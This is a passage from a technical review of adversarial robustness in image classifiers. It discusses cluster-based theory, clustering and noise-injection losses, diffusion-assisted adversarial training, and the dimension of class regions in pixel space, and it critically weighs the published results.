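Higher powers also make small, spread-out changes less effective. The worked example shows this for a network with one unit per centre and no biases, when the example is scaled so that each centre has length 1. The attack that defeats the averaging network, which now has length 0.1, adds 0.01 of each of the 50 negative centres to a positive input. With ordinary ReLUs, the negative units together respond with 50 × 0.01 = 0.5, about half the 0.99 from the input's own unit. With p = 3, they respond with 50 × 0.01³ = 0.00005, compared with 0.97.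 To change the answer, the attacker must move the input far towards one negative centre.

Min and Vidal proved that this one-unit-per-centre classifier withstands changes of size close to √2/2 ≈ 0.71 for p ≥ 2, while the averaging classifier fails at about 1/√k. They only conjectured that training finds the one-unit-per-centre classifier when p is at least 3 and the averaging classifier when p = 1. Li and colleagues later proved the p = 1 case for a slightly different network.

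*Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (Min and Vidal, 2025), a second paper, proves the first part. It shows that for p > 2, standard training without adversarial examples reaches a nearly optimal robust classifier. The proof assumes very small starting weights, little noise within clusters, equally many training inputs from each cluster and a squared-error loss. The paper also proves that no classifier is appreciably more robust. With equal numbers of positive and negative clusters, changes of length √2/2 make any classifier fail on at least half of the inputs. This limit is the 70 in the worked example. The most accurate classifier on clean data is close to the nearest-centre rule, so accuracy and robustness do not conflict in this setting.

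Adding layers did not have the same effect. In a simulation with 20 clusters in 2,000 dimensions, a two-layer ReLU network, a four-layer ReLU network, a network with smooth tanh units and a linear classifier all failed to become robust. The network with p = 3 came close to the theoretical limit.

The results on real images are encouraging, but they don't confirm the explanation. In the 2024 paper, raising p made networks more robust when telling even digits from odd ones, and slightly more accurate on clean images. The theory says this robustness should arise because units learn individual digits, but the units did not do so. Min and Vidal point instead to the hidden features, which varied in more directions when p was larger. The networks were also small, so the result is little evidence on whether changing the activation function could replace adversarial training in a large one.

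### What adversarial training learns from clusters

Adversarial training penalises solutions that a small change to the input can defeat, so it should discourage averaging. The closest direct test is a simulation by Li and colleagues with 10 clusters in 3,072 dimensions. Adversarial training with only two labels made the units align more with individual centres, although less clearly than training with cluster labels did. It also greatly improved robustness, to slightly below that of the network with cluster labels. The best limit on attack length during training was 40, close to half the distance between two centres (39). This suggests that the attacks were most useful when they were about as large as any classifier could tolerate.

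Most proofs about adversarial training concern classifiers simpler than real neural networks. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (Li and Li, 2024) reviews several proofs that it makes a linear classifier robust on mixtures of Gaussian clusters. In one such setting with ℓ2 attacks, standard training leads to the same classifier, so the result cannot explain why real networks need adversarial training.

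*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) extends this work to networks that receive a set of labelled examples along with each new input. The network uses those examples to compute the weight vector θ of a linear classifier. An attacker with an ℓ2 limit of ε√d can lower that classifier's lead by exactly ε√d·‖θ‖, so training can use the exact worst case. The paper proves that, with the other weights fixed, adversarial training of the last layer approaches the best achievable robust performance given enough data. But the classifier for each task is still linear. In the worked example, no linear classifier can tolerate more than 10 at every centre, so results of this kind cannot show how adversarial training might reach 70.

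Li and Li proved a difference between standard and adversarial training in a non-linear network, using data with a different structure. Each input consists of many patches, a few with a strong pattern for the correct class and many with a weak one. Suppose one patch has strength 10 and 100,000 patches have strength 1. The units in their network respond to weak patterns roughly in proportion to the cube of the strength, so at first the strong patch contributes 1,000 and the weak ones together contribute 100,000. Standard training therefore learns mainly the weak pattern. An attacker who can change every value by 1 can erase all the weak patches but only reduce the strong one from 10 to 9. Adversarial training suppresses the weak pattern and strengthens the strong one.

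This proof supports the general idea that adversarial training changes which patterns a network uses, but it does not show that the network learns individual cluster centres. The evidence for that still comes from the simulation.

### From artificial clusters to photographs

The theorems assume conditions far from those of real images. With σ = 1 and 100 perpendicular centres, the condition that Frei and colleagues use requires about 8 billion dimensions, so even the worked example, with 10,000 dimensions, does not meet it. The simulations suggest that the behaviour begins in far fewer dimensions. The example's arithmetic is correct for the averaging network however it arose, and only the claim that training must reach such a network depends on the condition.

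A larger problem is that CIFAR-10 classes do not form clear clusters in pixel space, as the distances Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues measured show. The theory fits the later layers of a network better, because their inputs are features that training has already grouped. For example, Li and colleagues found that features from CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, were much more similar within CIFAR-10 classes than between them. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses similar structure to obtain robustness guarantees. But robustness to changes in features gives robustness to changes in pixels only if the earlier layers do not amplify pixel changes too much.

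The number of clusters also limits how much averaging could explain. In the theory, the best possible tolerance is √(k/2) times the averaging network's, where k is the number of clusters. That factor is 7 for 100 clusters and 2.2 for ten. Paiton and colleagues measured a median boundary distance of 0.11 for a standard CIFAR-10 network, but the training images are far enough apart to allow at least 1.375, about 12 times as much. For averaging alone to explain that gap, CIFAR-10 would need about 300 hidden clusters, or 30 per class. Differences in pose, colour and background might produce that many, but this is a guess. Stretching in the earlier layers could explain much of the gap instead.

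Overlapping classes fit the theory even less well. Li and colleagues found averaging when the cosine between cluster centres rose to 0.009, which is still almost a right angle. Related classes such as cats and dogs probably overlap much more than that. Frei and colleagues conjecture that their results also hold with many more clusters, when no single plane can separate the two labels. Their proofs don't cover that case, or clusters that contain both labels.

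More overlap may make it harder to learn centres individually. *Learning Gaussian Multi-Index Models with Gradient Flow* (Simsek et al., 2025) studies a related problem in which a network must recover k hidden directions from numerical outputs instead of class labels. When the cosine between directions is below c / (c + k), where c is a constant, the solution that averages them is unstable, and training can move away from it. Above that threshold, the average becomes a stable minimum where training can get stuck. The threshold falls as k grows, so with many directions even a slight overlap can cause this. It is unknown whether the same happens with overlapping image classes.

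## Training a network to form clusters on purpose

If clusters make a network robust, a training loss that produces clusters should make it robust without any adversarial examples. Bai and colleagues' penalty on class scores partly tested this idea, but most of its gain of about one point came from better ordinary accuracy. Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues tested it more directly in *Rethinking Clustering for Robustness* (2020) with ClusTR (clustering training for robustness). They removed a network's last layer, trained its features to form clusters, and classified each image by its distance to the cluster centres.

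### A guarantee for nearest-centre classifiers

Suppose two classes have centres μ₁ and μ₂ in feature space, and an image's features φ(x) lie nearer to μ₁. If the feature map has Lipschitz constant L, the answer stays the same for every pixel change δ with

‖δ‖ < ( ‖φ(x) − μ₂‖² − ‖φ(x) − μ₁‖² ) / ( 2L ‖μ₂ − μ₁‖ )

The right-hand side is the distance from φ(x) to the plane of points equally far from both centres, divided by L. The formula is therefore the d / L rule applied to cluster centres, and it gives the same 0.6 for the earlier example with centres 10 apart and L = 5.

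Alfarra and colleagues call the guarantee tight. It is tight in the sense that L and the feature distances alone cannot guarantee a larger distance, because a map that multiplies its input by L reaches the plane at exactly this distance. Tsuzuku and colleagues found that the guarantee can still be far too small for a real network.

With more than two classes, they apply the formula to the two centres nearest to the image's features, which can overstate the guaranteed distance. Suppose L = 1 and the features are at 0 on a line, with their own class's centre at 1 and rival centres at 2 and −2.1. The boundary with the nearer rival is at 1.5, so the formula gives 1.5. But the boundary with the other rival is at −0.55, so a move of 0.6 in that direction changes the predicted class. The guarantee holds if one takes the smallest value over all rivals.

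### The loss that forms the clusters

Training could enlarge the guaranteed distance by raising the numerator or by lowering L, and ClusTR works on the numerator. It uses the Magnet Loss, which other researchers had developed for learning similarities between images. For an image whose nearest centre in its own class is μ, the loss is

max( 0, α + ‖φ(x) − μ‖² / 2s² + log Σᵥ exp(−‖φ(x) − μᵥ‖² / 2s²) )

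where the μᵥ are the centres of all other classes, s² is roughly the average squared distance from images to their own centres, and α sets how large a gap the loss demands. With a single rival centre, the logarithm and exponential cancel. The loss is then α minus the numerator of the guarantee divided by 2s², or zero if that is negative.

Dividing by s² means that doubling every feature leaves the loss unchanged, so training can't lower the loss just by rescaling the features. But the loss does not limit L. The standard networks that Su and colleagues trained to neural collapse had extremely tight clusters and 0% accuracy under attack, so a network can have a low value of this loss and still have no useful tolerance.

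Alfarra and colleagues took a ResNet-18 with 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after standard training and trained it on clean images with the Magnet Loss for 30 more passes. They used two clusters per class and recomputed the centres after every pass. Clustering had to be part of the training. When they fitted centres to the features of an ordinary network with 95.0% accuracy and classified images by distance to those centres, accuracy fell to 21.6%. This is surprising given neural collapse, in which the nearest class mean predicts the network's answer. Shorter training or poorly placed centres might explain the difference.

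They computed guaranteed distances only for two artificial two-class problems, using a network small enough to estimate L closely. For photographs, their evidence comes from attacks.

### Does ClusTR beat adversarial training?

The attack was the iterated one that Mądry and colleagues use, with ten random restarts and a limit of 8/255. The table gives accuracy after 100 steps. Free adversarial training is a faster variant that reuses gradient computations.

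| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | SVHN, clean | SVHN, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.01% | 0.00% | 98.38% | 0.00% |
| Magnet Loss from a random start | 83.14% | 22.54% | 91.95% | 38.59% |
| ClusTR | 87.34% | 47.76% | 94.28% | 50.77% |
| Free adversarial training | 85.96% | 46.19% | 86.98% | 46.06% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 56.43% | 91.63% | 55.28% |
| ClusTR with one-step TRADES | 91.03% | 74.04% | 95.06% | 84.75% |

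Under a 20-step attack, ClusTR beat free adversarial training by 2.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.3 on SVHN. The claim that ClusTR beats adversarial training by up to 4% comes from this attack and holds only against the free variant. TRADES did better than ClusTR on both datasets. When the attack ran for 100 steps on CIFAR-10, ClusTR lost 1.3 points and free adversarial training lost only 0.1, which reduced ClusTR's lead to 1.6 points. A longer attack might have reduced the lead further.

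The last row gives more reason for doubt. The method there is ClusTR plus a TRADES penalty computed from single-step attacks, and its 74.04% equals the best CIFAR-10 figure that Brau and colleagues could cite in 2026. A ResNet-18 trained in 2020 on CIFAR-10 alone is unlikely to be that robust. On SVHN, the same method kept 80.00% accuracy at a limit of 16/255, while the published figure for adversarial training was 33% at the smaller limit of 12/255.

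Accuracy also falls in an odd pattern. On CIFAR-10 the combined method lost 9.5 points between no attack and a limit of 2/255, then only 7.5 more by 8/255. Adversarially trained networks usually lose little at first and more later. One would expect a quick drop and then a plateau if the attack fooled the images that were easy to attack and made little progress on the rest.

An attack could get stuck where the loss is flat or nearly flat. With α = 12.5, the probability of all rival clusters together is at most about 4 in a million for an image that meets the margin. The ordinary classification loss is then nearly flat around the image and may provide poor directions. Alfarra and colleagues tried an attack that raises the Magnet Loss instead, and it lowered the combined method's accuracy from 74.04% to 66.52% on CIFAR-10 and from 84.75% to 78.79% on SVHN. But the Magnet Loss, as they define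 it, is exactly zero around images that meet the margin, so this attack also has no slope to follow there.

Alfarra and colleagues don't report that attack for ClusTR alone. If ClusTR lost the same proportion as the combined method, its 47.76% would fall to about 43%, below free adversarial training, although a better attack might lower free adversarial training's figure too. The paper has no AutoAttack results, and they decline to claim robustness beyond the attack they used. Their experiments make it plausible that a clustering loss gives some robustness without adversarial examples, but don't show that it matches adversarial training.

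### Pulling noisy images towards the clean cluster

ClusTR trains only on clean images. In *Training More Robust Classification Model via Discriminative Loss and Gaussian Noise Injection*, Nguyen, Gamboa and colleagues (2024) also train the network on where the features of noisy copies should be. They keep the usual last layer and classification loss, and add three main terms that act on the features just before that layer. In the table, m is the centre of an image's class, q(x) is the image's features, and δᵥ and δ_d are distances chosen in advance.

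| Term | Penalty | Zero when |
|---|---|---|
| Compactness | max(0, ‖m − q(x)‖ − δᵥ)² | every clean image is within δᵥ of its centre |
| Margin | max(0, δ_d − distance from m to the nearest boundary plane) | every centre is at least δ_d from its boundary planes |
| Noise | max(0, ‖m − q(x + noise)‖ − δᵥ)² | every noisy image is within δᵥ of the clean centre |

The margin formula applies to a centre on the correct side of its planes, and a centre on the wrong side gets a larger penalty. An optional fourth term stops the centres from drifting outwards.

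Suppose δᵥ = 1, δ_d = 3, and the first two terms reach zero on the training images. Two images of the same class are then at most 2 apart. Each image is at least 2 from any boundary plane of its class, so images of different classes are at least 4 apart. Nguyen and colleagues prove more generally that when both terms are zero and δ_d is more than twice δᵥ, any two images of the same class are closer together than any two images of different classes.

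They also prove that neither compactness nor margin is enough alone. A network can satisfy a compactness penalty by shrinking its features, or a margin penalty by enlarging them, without learning anything, because the last layer can compensate for any rescaling. Using both penalties rules this out, since shrinking the features also reduces the margin and enlarging them makes the clusters less compact.

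Only the noise term limits how far a pixel change moves the features, and it covers random changes rather than the worst one. If the noise and margin terms both reach zero, noisy training images are also at least δ_d − δᵥ from the boundary planes and keep their labels. The noise term aligns whole classes, so a noisy cat image may land anywhere in the cat cluster, not necessarily near the original image. Nguyen and colleagues argue that this looser requirement leaves the network more freedom to learn useful features.

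Their two-dimensional plots of CIFAR-10 features fit this division of labour. After training on clean images alone, the features of noisy images from different classes overlap. Adding noisy images to ordinary training separates these classes better but makes the classes of clean images less distinct. The full method keeps the classes separate for both clean and noisy images. This suggests that exposure to noise provides the tolerance, while the clustering terms help preserve the arrangement of clean images, although such plots show the pattern only roughly.

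The paper also links noise training to curvature. It proves that training with Gaussian noise reduces the eigenvalues of the Hessian of the loss, and that lower curvature makes features more stable in noise. A standard approximation gives the idea: for small noise with standard deviation σ,

average loss on noisy copies ≈ loss on the clean image + ½σ² × (sum of the eigenvalues)

so keeping the noisy loss low puts pressure on the sum. The pressure on any single direction is weak, however. At σ = 0.05, one eigenvalue of 40 adds only 0.05 to the average loss if the others are zero, yet in the earlier example an eigenvalue of 40 cut the lower bound on boundary distance from nearly 1 to 0.2.

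Nguyen and colleagues report substantial gains on images with random parts hidden or with reduced resolution, even though the networks had trained only on Gaussian noise. This suggests that the method does more than memorise one kind of noise. But no one chose these changes to fool the network, so the gains are little evidence of robustness to adversarial perturbations.

### Robust accuracy in 2026

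The most robust networks on standard tests still rely on adversarial training, now with millions of artificial images made by diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it step by step. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) also use a diffusion model during adversarial training itself. They train the classifier to match its features for an attacked image to the diffusion model's internal activations for a slightly noisy version of the original. A small extra network translates between the two feature spaces, and they discard both it and the diffusion model after training.

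The table gives accuracy on clean images and under AutoAttack, with ℓ∞ limits of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. All the networks had adversarial training with generated images. Vision transformers (ViT) process an image as a sequence of patches. ConvNeXt is a recent convolutional design.

| Dataset and network | Clean | AutoAttack | Clean, with matching | AutoAttack, with matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
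| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 92.44% | 67.31% | 93.17% | 67.86% |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-B/2 | 94.35% | 71.31% | 95.13% | 72.03% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | 74.40% | 54.34% | 76.30% | 56.42% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 74.67% | 54.88% | 76.86% | 55.53% |

The CIFAR-10 vision transformer was trained with 50 million generated images. Training the WideResNet with 20 million images instead of 1 million, and for longer, raised its AutoAttack accuracy from 63.35% to 67.31%. This agrees with Prach and Lampert's finding that the amount of data limits robustness on new images.

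Feature matching contributes less, mainly by raising accuracy on clean images. Of the images that the CIFAR-10 vision transformer classified correctly when clean, 75.6% were still classified correctly under AutoAttack without matching and 75.7% with it. Matching lowered this share from 73.5% to 72.2% for the ImageNet vision transformer and raised it from 73.0% to 73.9% for ConvNeXt. It had a clearer effect against ℓ2 attacks, which the networks had not trained on. For attacks of length 0.5, the share for the CIFAR-10 vision transformer rose from 76.3% to 77.5%.

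The diffusion model's activations were not robust enough to replace adversarial training. A linear classifier trained on them resisted very small attacks better than a standard network but was much less robust than an adversarially trained one. Training on noisy images does not fully explain why the activations were useful. When Huang and colleagues trained the same kind of encoder to classify noisy images and used its features as the target instead, robust accuracy was 62.62%, compared with 64.09% for the diffusion target and 63.35% with no matching.

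### Robust features that are easier to take apart

Huang and colleagues also examined how these networks store information. One hypothesis is that networks pack more features into their activations than there are dimensions, so the features overlap and an attacker can exploit the interference. Nobody can measure this overlap directly in a large network, so researchers usually train a sparse autoencoder instead. This second network learns a large dictionary of patterns and rebuilds each activation from only a few of them. If the error is small, the activations are easier to disentangle.

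Huang and colleagues trained such autoencoders on ImageNet vision transformers, allowing 8, 16 or 32 patterns per activation. Adding generated images to adversarial training improved robustness and reduced the rebuilding error, and so did adding feature matching. This repeats an earlier finding that adversarial training makes features easier to disentangle, but in more robust networks. The result is a correlation across a few training methods, and they did not change the overlap alone to test whether that affects robustness.

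Features that are easy to disentangle don't necessarily form tighter clusters. If a network were fully collapsed, an autoencoder could rebuild its features perfectly with one pattern per class. But it could also do well if each image combined a few shared parts, such as wheels and windows, and the images within a class were spread widely. The rebuilding error can be low in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the clusters are tight.

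Another measurement favours the second. Huang and colleagues counted how many principal components, the directions along which features vary most, a CIFAR-10 network needs to keep 99% of its clean accuracy. For comparison, ten fully collapsed classes span only nine dimensions. After ordinary adversarial training, the network needed 14 components without feature matching and 42 with it. When generated images were used, it needed 11 without matching and 15 with it. Matching also spread features more evenly through feature space. So generated images made the useful features more compact and feature matching made them less compact, yet both raised robust accuracy. The effect of matching would be hard to explain if tighter clusters were the main cause of robustness.

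### Feedback connections and random deactivation

In the brain, later visual areas send signals back to earlier ones, while most image classifiers pass information only forwards. In *Sensory Robustness through Top-Down Feedback and Neural Stochasticity in Recurrent Vision Models* (2025), the Tübingen neuroscientists Greco, D'Alessandro and colleagues tested whether such feedback makes a network more robust. Their approach changes the network's design rather than using a loss on its features. The results below come from the preprint. The study has since appeared in the journal *Patterns*, according to a press release, idw's *Brain research* (2026).

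*Feedback Needs Noise* (Maier, 2026) reports experiments on small networks trained on images from CIFAR-10 and later CIFAR-100. Each network had three convolutional layers, processed the same image for ten steps and gave an answer at each step. Some had connections from the last layer back to the first, and the others had wider layers instead, so that both kinds had about 1.6 million weights. Each kind was trained with and without dropout, which silenced each unit with probability one half, and there were several networks of each of the four resulting types. All four types reached about 70% accuracy on clean images.

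Greco and colleagues tested the networks with Gaussian noise added to between 5% and 95% of the pixels. Feedback made networks less accurate without dropout but more accurate with it, and networks with both were the most accurate of the four types as noise increased. The researchers drew fresh noise at each of the ten steps, so part of the advantage could come from averaging over several noisy views, which would not help with a single noisy photograph.

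Under strong attacks, feedback also improved accuracy in the networks trained without dropout, which doesn't quite fit the summary that feedback helps only with dropout. Combining the two was again best. The differences were modest, with plotted accuracies between about 34% and 40% at the largest attack limit, 0.05. The attack was also only single-step FGSM, so these results are weak evidence of robustness. An earlier study, *On the role of feedback in visual processing* (2021), used iterated attacks and found feedback useful against them, in networks where feedback follows a fixed rule for correcting predictions.

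Greco and colleagues link the benefit to the number of dimensions that the first layer's activations occupy. Merging in the feedback signal lowered the estimated number for clean, noisy and attacked images alike only in networks with both feedback and dropout. They suggest that dropout stops units from relying too closely on each other, while feedback confines the activity to fewer dimensions. But activations can occupy few dimensions without forming clusters, as points spread along a line do. Moreover, for noisy images, the merged activations occupied more dimensions with dropout than without it, even though the networks with dropout were more accurate.

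### What the interventions show about cause

To show that clusters cause robustness, an experiment would have to tighten the clusters without altering how much the network stretches pixel changes, then test the network with a strong attack. None of these experiments does that. The noise term and feature matching both act on altered images, so they directly train the network to tolerate alterations. ClusTR comes closest because it trains only on clean images, but Alfarra and colleagues did not measure L on photographs. With the same clustering loss, starting from a trained network instead of a random one also raised accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 from 22.54% to 47.76%. The measured robustness must therefore depend on something besides the choice of loss, such as how well training minimised it, how much the network stretches pixel changes, or how easily the attack got stuck.

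The better-supported claim is that a network is robust when altered images stay in the right cluster. That is close to a description of robustness, and it doesn't explain how training achieves it. A follow-up to ClusTR could test whether robustness comes from tighter clusters or from features that move less when pixels change. It would attack the clustered network and the standard network it started from with AutoAttack, then measure how far pixel changes of the same length move each network's features, relative to the distance between class centres. If the clustered network resists attacks and its features move just as far, the tighter clusters explain its robustness. If its features move less, the clustering loss has worked by reducing that movement, and the clusters may be only a by-product.

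## How much of image space a network assigns to each class

The clusters discussed so far consist of photographs and slightly altered copies, but a network also labels every other point in pixel space, often with high confidence. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) argue that small changes can fool a network because each class takes up so much of pixel space that every image lies close to inputs the network confidently puts in other classes.

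They mainly study the perceptual manifold of a class, the set of all inputs to which the network gives that class a probability above 0.9. They compare it with the set of images that a person would confidently put in the class, using the dataset's photographs to represent that set.

### Sampling the region and measuring its dimension

To draw one sample for the class "cat", Salvatore and colleagues start from noise, with each pixel value chosen at random between 0 and 1. They move the image in small steps along the gradient that raises the probability of "cat", clipping pixel values to the 0–1 range after each step, and stop once the probability passes 0.9. This is an ordinary targeted attack, except that it starts from noise and has no limit on how much the image can change. They draw as many as a million samples per class and estimate the dimension of each class's set of samples in two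 ways.

The participation ratio describes how the samples spread out as a whole. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances along the principal directions of the samples, it equals

(Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ²

If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10. If they vary in three directions with variances of 4, 1 and 1, the ratio is 36 / 18 = 2, which is less than 3 because one direction has most of the variance.

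The two-nearest-neighbour estimate comes from *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (2017) and uses only short distances. For each sample, it divides the distance to the second-nearest sample by the distance to the nearest. In d dimensions, the share of samples for which this ratio exceeds μ is μ⁻ᵈ, so the median ratio is 1.41 in two dimensions, 1.035 in 20 and 1.0014 in 500. The estimate is the d that best fits the observed ratios. It is too low when there are too few samples, so Salvatore and colleagues treat their large estimates as lower limits.

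The table compares the two kinds of sets. CLIP has no fixed classes. It scores how well an image matches a text by the cosine between their features, so its set for a given text contains every image whose cosine with that text is at least 0.6.

| Network and images | Pixel dimensions | Participation ratio, network | Participation ratio, photographs | Two-neighbour estimate, network | Two-neighbour estimate, photographs |
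|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,000 | about 10 | at least 500 | about 20 |
| CLIP, small images, "cat" | 3,072 | 2,650 | 10 | at least 412 | 21 |
| CLIP, small images, "truck" | 3,072 | 2,652 | 11 | at least 420 | 23 |
| Standard ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 | – | – |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 | at least 3,450 | about 45 |

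The low figures for photographs are plausible. *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022) gives a higher participation ratio, 260, for single CIFAR-10 classes, but it also reports that about 98 directions hold 90% of a class's variance. That limits the ratio to about 121, so the 260 must come from a different formula or an error.

Salvatore and colleagues call the gap exponential misalignment, because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. In their view, networks confidently assign a class to exponentially many images that no person would put in it. The samples from standard networks and CLIP look like static.

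### Why a high-dimensional region could lie close to every image

In a room, a random point is usually closer to a given wall-to-wall sheet than to a given wire, because it can miss the wire in two directions and the sheet in only one. Salvatore and colleagues apply the same idea to pixel space. They model a class as a d-dimensional ellipsoid with a random centre in D-dimensional pixel space, and derive its average squared distance from a random image:

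(D − d) / 6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

Here R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's semi-axes. The first term adds 1/6 for each direction in which the ellipsoid has no extent, because 1/6 is the average squared difference between two random values from 0 to 1. For CIFAR-10 this term is about 509 when d = 20, 12 when d = 3,000 and 2 when d = 3,060. The average squared distance between two random noise images is 512.

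The second term depends on the ellipsoid's size. Within the ellipsoid's own d directions, a random image typically lies √(d/6) from the centre, and the ellipsoid comes near it only if it extends about that far. If R is zero, the two terms add up to 512 for every d, so dimension alone doesn't determine distance. A very small region of full dimension is as far from a typical image as a single point is.

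In Salvatore and colleagues' simulation, the semi-axes ranged evenly from 6 to 30, which gives R ≈ 19.3 and a second term of about 11 at full dimension. They report a squared distance of about 50. The formula gives too low a value because it replaces the ellipsoid with a sphere of radius R, while the image lies well outside the ellipsoid along its short axes. Solving for the nearest point on the ellipsoid gives about 52, close to the simulated value.

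A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, which is about 60 times the median boundary distance of 0.11 that Paiton and colleagues measured for a standard CIFAR-10 network. The ellipsoid also couldn't fit in pixel space, because its volume is more than 10²⁷⁰ times as large. The model shows that extra dimensions can bring a large region closer, but it doesn't reproduce the distances at which attacks succeed.

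### The test on 18 networks

If the argument is right, more robust networks should have perceptual manifolds of lower dimension, and those manifolds should lie further from a random image. Salvatore and colleagues tested both predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking based on AutoAttack with perturbations limited to 8/255.

Their plots support both. Dimension fell as robust accuracy rose, by either measure. The average squared distance from the starting noise to the finished sample was close to zero for the networks with the highest dimensions and about 600 for those with the lowest. Nobody had trained these networks to have low-dimensional classes. On ImageNet, 13 networks showed the same two trends when results were averaged over nine classes, with a probability threshold of 0.8.

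Even the most robust CIFAR-10 networks had an average participation ratio of about 250 and a two-neighbour estimate of about 150, far above the values for photographs. Most of their samples still looked like noise. The exceptions came from the classes with the lowest dimensions:

| Robust accuracy | Participation ratio | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| 43.21% | 1,397 (dog) to 3,016 (frog) | none recognisable |
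| 60.04% | 307 and 289 (dog and horse) | recognisable in these two classes |
| 71.07% | 140, 133 and 80 (horse, dog and deer) | recognisable in these three classes |

The lower-dimensional samples still varied in different ways from photographs. Salvatore and colleagues found that the main directions of variation in the two sets were only slightly better aligned than chance, even for the most robust networks. They also compared spatial frequencies. In photographs, power falls roughly with the inverse square of the frequency, so broad shapes are much stronger than fine detail. Samples from standard networks had equal power at all frequencies, like white noise. Samples from robust networks were closer to the pattern in photographs but did not match it.

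The network in the first row of the table withstands AutoAttack on 43% of test images, compared with 0% for the standard network, yet its frog class has nearly the same dimension as the standard network's classes. Much of the improvement in robust accuracy can therefore happen while some classes still spread over almost every direction. This is evidence against the strong version of the claim, that adversarial robustness requires low-dimensional classes.

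By this argument, attacks should also tend to end in the classes with the highest dimensions, since an image is at risk from the regions of other classes. Tian and colleagues' adversarially trained network labelled attacked cat images as dogs nearly twice as often as it labelled them as frogs, yet in the 43% network the dog class had the lowest dimension and the frog class the highest. These are different networks, so the mismatch is only weak evidence that the similarity of two classes matters more than the dimension of either.

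### How much the starting noise decides

For standard networks, the high dimension comes almost entirely from the noise each search starts with. Uniform noise varies equally in all 3,072 directions, and a search that ends close to its starting point leaves that variation in place, whatever the target class is. If every search moves the image by less than 0.5, in whatever direction, the participation ratio of the results must stay above 3,000.

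A finite number of samples lowers the participation ratio somewhat, and *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) shows that the bias is strong when samples are few. For N samples of noise that is equally strong in D directions, the ratio is about D / (1 + D/N). A million images of pure noise would therefore have a ratio of about 3,063 at CIFAR-10 size and 130,800 at ImageNet size, close to the values reported for the two standard networks. A rough calculation for the two-neighbour estimate gives about 470 for CIFAR-10-sized noise, compared with the reported 500. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes a similar effect in language models, where evenly spread estimation noise pulls the participation ratio towards the full number of dimensions.

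CLIP's results fit this reading. Salvatore and colleagues also sampled images for the nonsense text "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg", and the dimension they measured was statistically indistinguishable from the dimension for real descriptions. They take this as a sign that CLIP's perception matches ours poorly, but the same result would occur if the measurement mostly returned the dimension of the starting noise.

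Starting from photographs should give a very different dimension for the same network. Short searches would end at photographs with faint changes, which would have a participation ratio of roughly 10, like the originals. Salvatore and colleagues repeated their searches from photographs for the class "truck" and found that the distances were slightly shorter than from noise and strongly correlated with them across networks. This answers the objection that distances from noise are uninformative about distances from real images. But they checked the distance, and the starting point would change the dimension most.

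They also checked the effect of sample size. On CIFAR-10, the participation ratio levelled off as the number of samples approached a million. The two-neighbour estimate kept growing roughly with the logarithm of the number of samples, but the ranking of the networks stayed the same. The 2017 paper takes a plateau as the sign that a dimension is well defined, so the estimate's ranking is more trustworthy than its values. Neither check tests the effect of the choice of starting point.

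It is still remarkable that nearly every noise image is close to one that the network confidently classifies as a cat, and likewise for every other class. This is the same weakness to small chosen changes that networks show on photographs. A participation ratio of 3,000 is another way of describing this weakness, so it can't also explain it.

The same reasoning accounts for part of the trend across networks. Small changes don't alter a robust network's answer much, so the search has to travel further. This makes the result depend more on the patterns the network responds to and less on the noise. A lower dimension could then be a consequence of robustness rather than its cause. The searches also differed between networks, since some, mostly those on the more robust networks, needed added noise or momentum to reach the threshold. The search failed for two combinations of network and class,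 one with dogs and one with horses.

### Thresholds, distance and volume

Robust networks are less confident than standard ones, so a fixed probability threshold selects different kinds of input in each. On ImageNet, Salvatore and colleagues note that robust networks give correctly classified photographs a probability of about 60–70%, while standard ones often give 85% or more. Typical photographs therefore pass a threshold of 0.8 in a standard network but not in a robust one. CLIP's threshold is even stricter, because the cosine similarity between a photograph and a short description is usually only about 0.3, half of what the definition requires.

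The threshold also has the same weakness as boundary thickness. Halving the weights and bias of a linear classifier doubles the distance from the decision boundary to the point where the probability reaches 0.9, without moving the boundary. The lower confidence of robust networks could therefore account for part of their greater distance. A fairer comparison would choose each network's threshold so that the same share of test photographs passes it.

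The distances are also too large to describe ordinary attacks. A squared distance of 600 means the image moved by about 24, while the usual CIFAR-10 attack moves it by at most 1.74. An attack limited to 1.74 still fools the 71% network on more than a quarter of test images. The gap is partly because Salvatore and colleagues require high confidence in one chosen class, while an attacker needs only any wrong label. Their search also follows the gradient without looking for the shortest route, so it gives an upper limit on the distance needed.

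The comparison with people has a similar difficulty. Suppose someone would still recognise a picture of a cat after any sufficiently faint change to its pixels. The set of pictures this person would call a cat then extends in all 3,072 directions, though only slightly in most of them. The same is true of every network's perceptual manifold, robust or not, because the network's probabilities change continuously with the pixels. All these sets have the full dimension in the strict sense, but they differ in how far they extend in each direction.

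This weakens the two-neighbour comparison most, because faint noise has its greatest effect at short distances. The participation ratio is less sensitive to noise. If CIFAR-10 pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.25, adding noise with σ = 0.1 to every photograph would raise the ratio only from 10 to about 13. The gap between photographs and samples is therefore real, but it is a gap between photographs and the results of a search, not between two complete sets of recognisable images.

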